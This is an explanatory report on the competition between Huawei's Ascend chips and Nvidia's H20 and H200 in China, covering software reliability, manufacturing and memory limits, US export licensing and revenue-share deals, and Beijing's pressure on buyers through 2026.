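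Under sustained load, the chips sometimes accessed out-of-range memory addresses, which shut down the server. Yu couldn't find the cause inside CANN's compiled kernels and instead set up a program that checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure.

The grading model's total output peaked at about four simultaneous request streams. With six, requests piled up and the speed of each stream fell to about a fifth. Huawei's engineers served 96 requests per 910C in their own tests, although they used a different model and a much larger system.

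Both of Yu's models eventually worked correctly. The vision model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, at least matching its score in the software it was built for. Yu concludes that engineering time costs more than the chips. The study wasn't a controlled comparison with Nvidia hardware, and Yu chose models with new features that the plug-in's developers had barely tested. A company with a simpler model might have had less trouble, but in 2024 it would have had to use an older version of CANN.

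### Training on Ascend

Software faults disrupt training more than inference. An operator can restart one inference server while the others keep serving users. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks and exchange results at every step, so a fault in one can stop them all.

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use after the success of R1. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems and couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It switched to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025),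 which relays the same Financial Times report.

Patel and colleagues also report that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. They write that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware in September 2025. Support for Ascend improved the following year. The Information (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 would be able to run on Huawei's latest chips, which refers to inference, not training.

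Other companies have trained models on Chinese chips. iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and the company followed it a year later with a reasoning model, Spark X1. Huawei has trained its own language models, including the Pangu family, on Ascend chips. According to Blablová and Rahman, the training runs Huawei had disclosed by July 2025 used several thousand chips each, compared with hundreds of thousands for the world's largest runs.

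Huawei's MindVL models, which process images and text, are a more limited example of training on Ascend chips. The smaller version has about 8 billion parameters and averaged 86.5 on six image benchmarks, compared with 86.4 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Chen and colleagues say it needed only 10% as much training data. However, they built MindVL from already trained models, including the vision component of a larger Qwen2.5-VL model, and the 10% figure excludes the data used to train those. The larger version, with 671 billion parameters, started from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips. Huawei then trained it on just over 100 billion more tokens. MindVL shows that Ascend chips can continue the training of a very large model, which takes less work than training one from scratch.

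Three people told Reuters in 2024 that ByteDance also planned to train a model mainly on the 910B. The model would be less powerful than the company's existing Doubao model, and ByteDance couldn't set a date because it had too few chips and they were too slow. A ByteDance spokesman denied that the company was developing a new model.

Most Chinese developers stayed with Nvidia for training because they preferred its software and its faster chips. Blablová and Rahman counted 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. This is weak evidence about the H20, which went on sale only in 2024. DeepSeek mainly used the much faster H800, along with some H20s. Tencent may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, according to the Institute for Progress, but the H20's low computing speed made it a poor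 choice for training.

### Huawei's output and the memory bottleneck

At first, Huawei's main difficulty was manufacturing the compute dies. Less than half of the dies from SMIC's 7-nanometre process were usable, compared with about 90% at TSMC, according to reports cited by Blablová and Rahman. SMIC also had to divide its limited capacity between Ascend chips and Huawei's phone processors. Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024) reported that Huawei needed tens of millions of phone processors a year and aimed to make hundreds of thousands of Ascends.

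The dies Huawei obtained from TSMC eased the shortage while SMIC expanded. Patel and colleagues estimated that in 2025 Huawei would have enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but would finish only 805,000 chips because it had too little HBM.

HBM is hard to make because manufacturers have to stack several memory dies and connect them with vertical wires. Each 910C needs eight stacks of 16 GB. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce HBM, so Huawei relied on foreign supplies from before the American controls of December 2024. Patel and colleagues put China's stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung had shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline.

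They expected CXMT to make about two million memory stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They predicted that Huawei's output would fall unless it got more foreign memory.

Epoch AI instead estimates that it will rise, from 800,000 Ascends in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. The main reason is that Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM, the Ascend 950PR:

| Chip, 2026 | Estimated output | Source of memory |
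|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei is making more chips partly by accepting slower memory. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips have the combined rated computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce worldwide in 2026.

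The US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* by McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire argues that even 800,000 a year would leave China short of computing power.

### Preference and availability

Sales figures can't show which chip Chinese companies preferred, because Huawei couldn't fill its orders. In the spring of 2024, buyers could get an H20 in little over a month, at a falling price. Alibaba ordered more than 30,000 H20s, according to DT Next's *Nvidia cuts China prices in Huawei chip fight, sources say*. ByteDance was still waiting for at least 70,000 910Bs that summer. Public procurement records showed that five state-linked buyers had expressed interest in the H20 over six months, compared with more than a dozen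 for the 910B, the South China Morning Post reported.

Buyers were willing to pay about 20% more for the 910B and wait longer for it. Possible reasons are its higher computing speed, the risk that Washington would ban the H20, and official pressure to buy Chinese chips. The records cover only part of the market, and state-linked buyers probably faced the most pressure to buy Chinese.

The surge in H20 orders in early 2025 is also hard to interpret. R1 had increased demand for inference, which suited the H20's high memory bandwidth, but companies were also buying ahead of a possible ban. They couldn't have bought that many chips from Huawei anyway, because their orders for about 1.3 million H20s in three months exceeded even the highest of these estimates of Huawei's output for all of 2025.

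How companies used their chips is better evidence of quality. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, although even the slowest 910B has about 1.9 times the H20's rated computing speed. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia for training despite official encouragement and help from Huawei's engineers. These decisions point to weaknesses in Huawei's software and reliability. Companies used both Huawei's chips and the H20 for inference, and the size of their H20 orders doesn't establish that they thought the H20 was better for it.

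## How Washington and Beijing closed the market for the H20

Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence for a little over a year, until the US government began requiring one in April 2025. When the government agreed that summer to grant licences, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The Commerce Department said it was also restricting the MI308, from Nvidia's American rival AMD, and equivalent products.

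BIS did this by writing to Nvidia, without publishing a new rule. US regulations allow the bureau to write to a single company and require a licence for a particular product because of how buyers might use it. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once. Shortly before Nvidia disclosed the requirement, the Institute for Progress published a paper urging BIS to send the company such a letter.

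The institute based its proposal on the rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops (200,000 TFLOPS) at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. The H20's peak in a 32-bit format is about 74 TFLOPS, so the limit is about 2,700 chips per data centre.

To stay below it, buyers would have had to spread the 1.3 million H20s on order over about 500 data centres, although AI developers gain a great deal from putting their chips in one place. The institute also calculated that Tencent would have needed at least four months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on a cluster below the limit. Tencent hadn't disclosed how long the training took, so the calculation doesn't prove a breach. BIS didn't need proof, however, because the requirement addressed a risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer,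 according to Nvidia's filing to investors.

According to the same filing, the requirement applies to the H20 and to any other chip that matches its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. To avoid the requirement, Nvidia would have had to slow the memory or the links, rather than cut computing speed again as it had under the 2023 thresholds. Fast memory was the H20's main advantage over Huawei's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that it could not modify the Hopper design any further.

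Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The actual charge was $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials.

### The dispute over a ban

Supporters of a ban argued that the H20 would greatly increase China's inference capacity and that Huawei couldn't make up for its loss. The Institute for Progress considered the H20 far more powerful at inference than any chip a non-American company sold in China. But in the tests on DeepSeek-R1, the 910C was more than twice as fast as the H20 for a service with many users.

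The institute's argument about volume was stronger. Under US regulations, a comparable product from elsewhere makes a control pointless only if it is available "in sufficient quantities". The institute argued that the 910C would fail this test even if it performed as well as the H20, because Huawei depended on a limited stock of foreign parts.

It also argued that a ban would benefit American buyers, because Nvidia could sell everything it made and cancelling H20 orders would free factory capacity for its faster chips. Nvidia rejected this in September 2025, saying that H20 sales had no effect on its supply of other products. The argument applies at most to future production, since H20s already built could not be converted into H100s.

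Huang argued against the ban, saying that Chinese companies would develop AI with or without Nvidia and that the United States was better off if they used American chips. A ban would give Huawei the revenue to improve its products and give Chinese developers a reason to write software for CANN instead of CUDA. Huang said that Nvidia had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

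Members of the Trump administration made the same case in July 2025. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the United States should not hand Huawei the entire Chinese market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology while selling them only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

Supporters of the ban replied that Huawei was already selling every chip it could make, so an H20 sold in China would add to the country's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Twenty former officials and security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick that month to oppose the sales. They argued that the H20 would help China's military as well as its companies. Nvidia answered that the H20 was not a military product and that China would not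 rely on American chips for government work, just as Washington would not rely on Chinese ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from considering different time horizons. Over a year or two, Huawei's supply of dies and memory limited its output, so a ban would leave Chinese companies with less computing power. Over a longer period, a protected home market could pay for new factories and attract developers, as Nvidia warned. Both arguments depended on Chinese companies being free to buy whatever Washington allowed Nvidia to sell.

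### Licences for a share of sales

On July 14, 2025, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it of licences. Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks in which China had agreed to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Reuters reported that Nvidia soon ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, on top of a stock of 600,000 to 700,000.

BIS began issuing licences in early August. The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. President Trump confirmed the arrangement on August 11 and said he had first asked for 20%.

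The arrangement had no clear legal form. Nvidia said in its quarterly report that month that officials expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it. The White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details.

Two laws stood in the way of the government taking a 15% share of revenue. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge fees for export licence applications, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the services the exporter used. The 15% share also depends on value. The government could have argued that Nvidia had agreed to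 pay, or that chips shipped from Taiwan are not exports from a US state. Nvidia was best placed to challenge the payment in court, but it wanted the licences.

### China's response to the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged security risks in the H20. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator told Nvidia to submit documents but published no evidence of a back door, a hidden means of access to the chip.

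The regulator could cite American policy proposals. In April, for example, the Institute for Progress had recommended that BIS reward companies for adding location checks to their chips. Its preferred method estimates a chip's location from signal delays, and the institute said this needed no extra hardware and would reveal only which country the chip was in. But it also wrote that the leading American chip companies had not adopted such methods. Location checks also would not by themselves let anyone turn a chip off.

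Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added in an August 5 statement that they had no "kill switches" or spyware either, and argued that building in such features would give hackers a way to attack the chips.

Officials also put pressure on the buyers. Reports of what they told companies differ:

- Bloomberg reported that the authorities had sent notices to state-owned and private companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for work connected with government or national security.
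- Reuters reported that the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies had asked companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips. The officials did not order them to stop buying.
- The Information reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told more than a dozen technology companies to suspend their purchases.

The Financial Times reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology were also behind the campaign, and that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior officials. The planning agency had already been encouraging data centres to use chips that met an energy-efficiency standard, which the H20 did not meet.

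These agencies gave informal guidance rather than publishing a ban, so a company could ignore the guidance without breaking a published rule. But large Chinese technology companies depend on the same regulators for many other approvals, so they had good reason to comply.

By August 22, Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the H20. The Information named Samsung, which supplied memory, and Amkor, which packaged the chips, and Reuters named the manufacturer Foxconn. Nvidia said only that it constantly adjusted its supply chain to market conditions. A few days later, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company could still ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in October if political obstacles were removed.

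Nvidia's reported H20 revenue shows how little it sold:

| Quarter ending | H20 revenue | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Sold before the licence requirement, which stopped a further $2.5 billion of shipments |
| July 27, 2025 | about $650 million | Sold to a customer outside China |
| October 26, 2025 | about $50 million | US licences available, but Chinese officials discouraging purchases |

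Without the licence requirement, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion worth of H20s in the first of these quarters. It estimated that the requirement cost it another $8 billion in the second. By the third quarter it had licences, yet it sold only $50 million worth, at most 2.5% of what Kress had thought possible. Kress attributed the lack of large orders to politics and growing competition in China. If the government had collected its 15% on all $50 million, it would have received $7.5 million.

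A lack of interest in Nvidia's chips is unlikely to explain the small sales in the third quarter, because Chinese companies had ordered very large numbers of H20s a few months earlier and Huawei could not have replaced them so quickly. In September, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had also told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

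### From the H20 to the H200

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has about 6.7 times the computing speed of the H20, which Washington had restricted eight months earlier.

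BIS began to review applications for the H200 case by case in January 2026. The government also began collecting its share through a 25% import tariff on Nvidia's chips, which had to enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The Constitution bans taxes on exports, so an import tariff was probably easier to defend than the 15% arrangement.

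Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, after China began granting import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

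By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, Reuters reported. Another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the stored chips should already have had their American licences, leaving Chinese import policy as the remaining obstacle.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended on October 25, 2026. This was about half its H20 revenue in the quarter when Washington imposed the licence requirement. On November 17, Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left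 Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

The day before, BIS had released its rule on Chinese companies renting computing power from data centres abroad. Its provisions include the following:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than the permitted 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 758 H200s.
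- Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and operators must count linked sites together, according to Morrison Foerster.
- Overseas data centres serving Chinese companies have to identify their end users, as Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported.
- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers. BIS considers these countries more likely to be used for diverting chips.

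The rule, which took effect on November 19, makes it harder for Chinese companies to use H200s in overseas data centres, although Beijing wanted them to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. The H20 scores too low for the rule to cover it, so its own licence requirement remains the main American restriction on it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Huang, who had returned as chief executive, was still defending sales to China in early December, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

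On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he refused to appear on December 17. Nvidia had not announced any new shipments to China by December 5.

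### Huawei's position in 2026

The research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025. It predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei's would rise to about 50%, ABC News reported in June.

In September 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report based on an article in The Register. Huawei acknowledged that reliable figures for Nvidia's market share were hard to get, but the claim is plausible because H200 deliveries to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its second fiscal quarter.

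Xu admitted that Chinese chips were slower than imported ones but said that customers could count on getting them. But Xu also said that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand even in China. According to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026), the 910C had sold out by late August, and Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200.

These reports support part of each side's case in the dispute over the H20. Huawei took the lead in China, as Nvidia had warned, but lacked the capacity to replace Nvidia's chips, as the Institute for Progress had argued. The reports don't show how much of Huawei's gain came from the American ban. ServerNews describes China's push for domestic chips as a reaction to the ban, but Chinese officials had been encouraging companies to buy them before April 2025, and continued to restrict Nvidia's sales after Washington offered licences.

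Developers also seem to be becoming less dependent on CUDA. Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon said that leading AI laboratories considered CUDA less important than they had two years earlier. HiSilicon has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek, which had returned to Nvidia's chips for training only a year before, released software tools in autumn 2026 to make Ascend chips easier for other developers to use.
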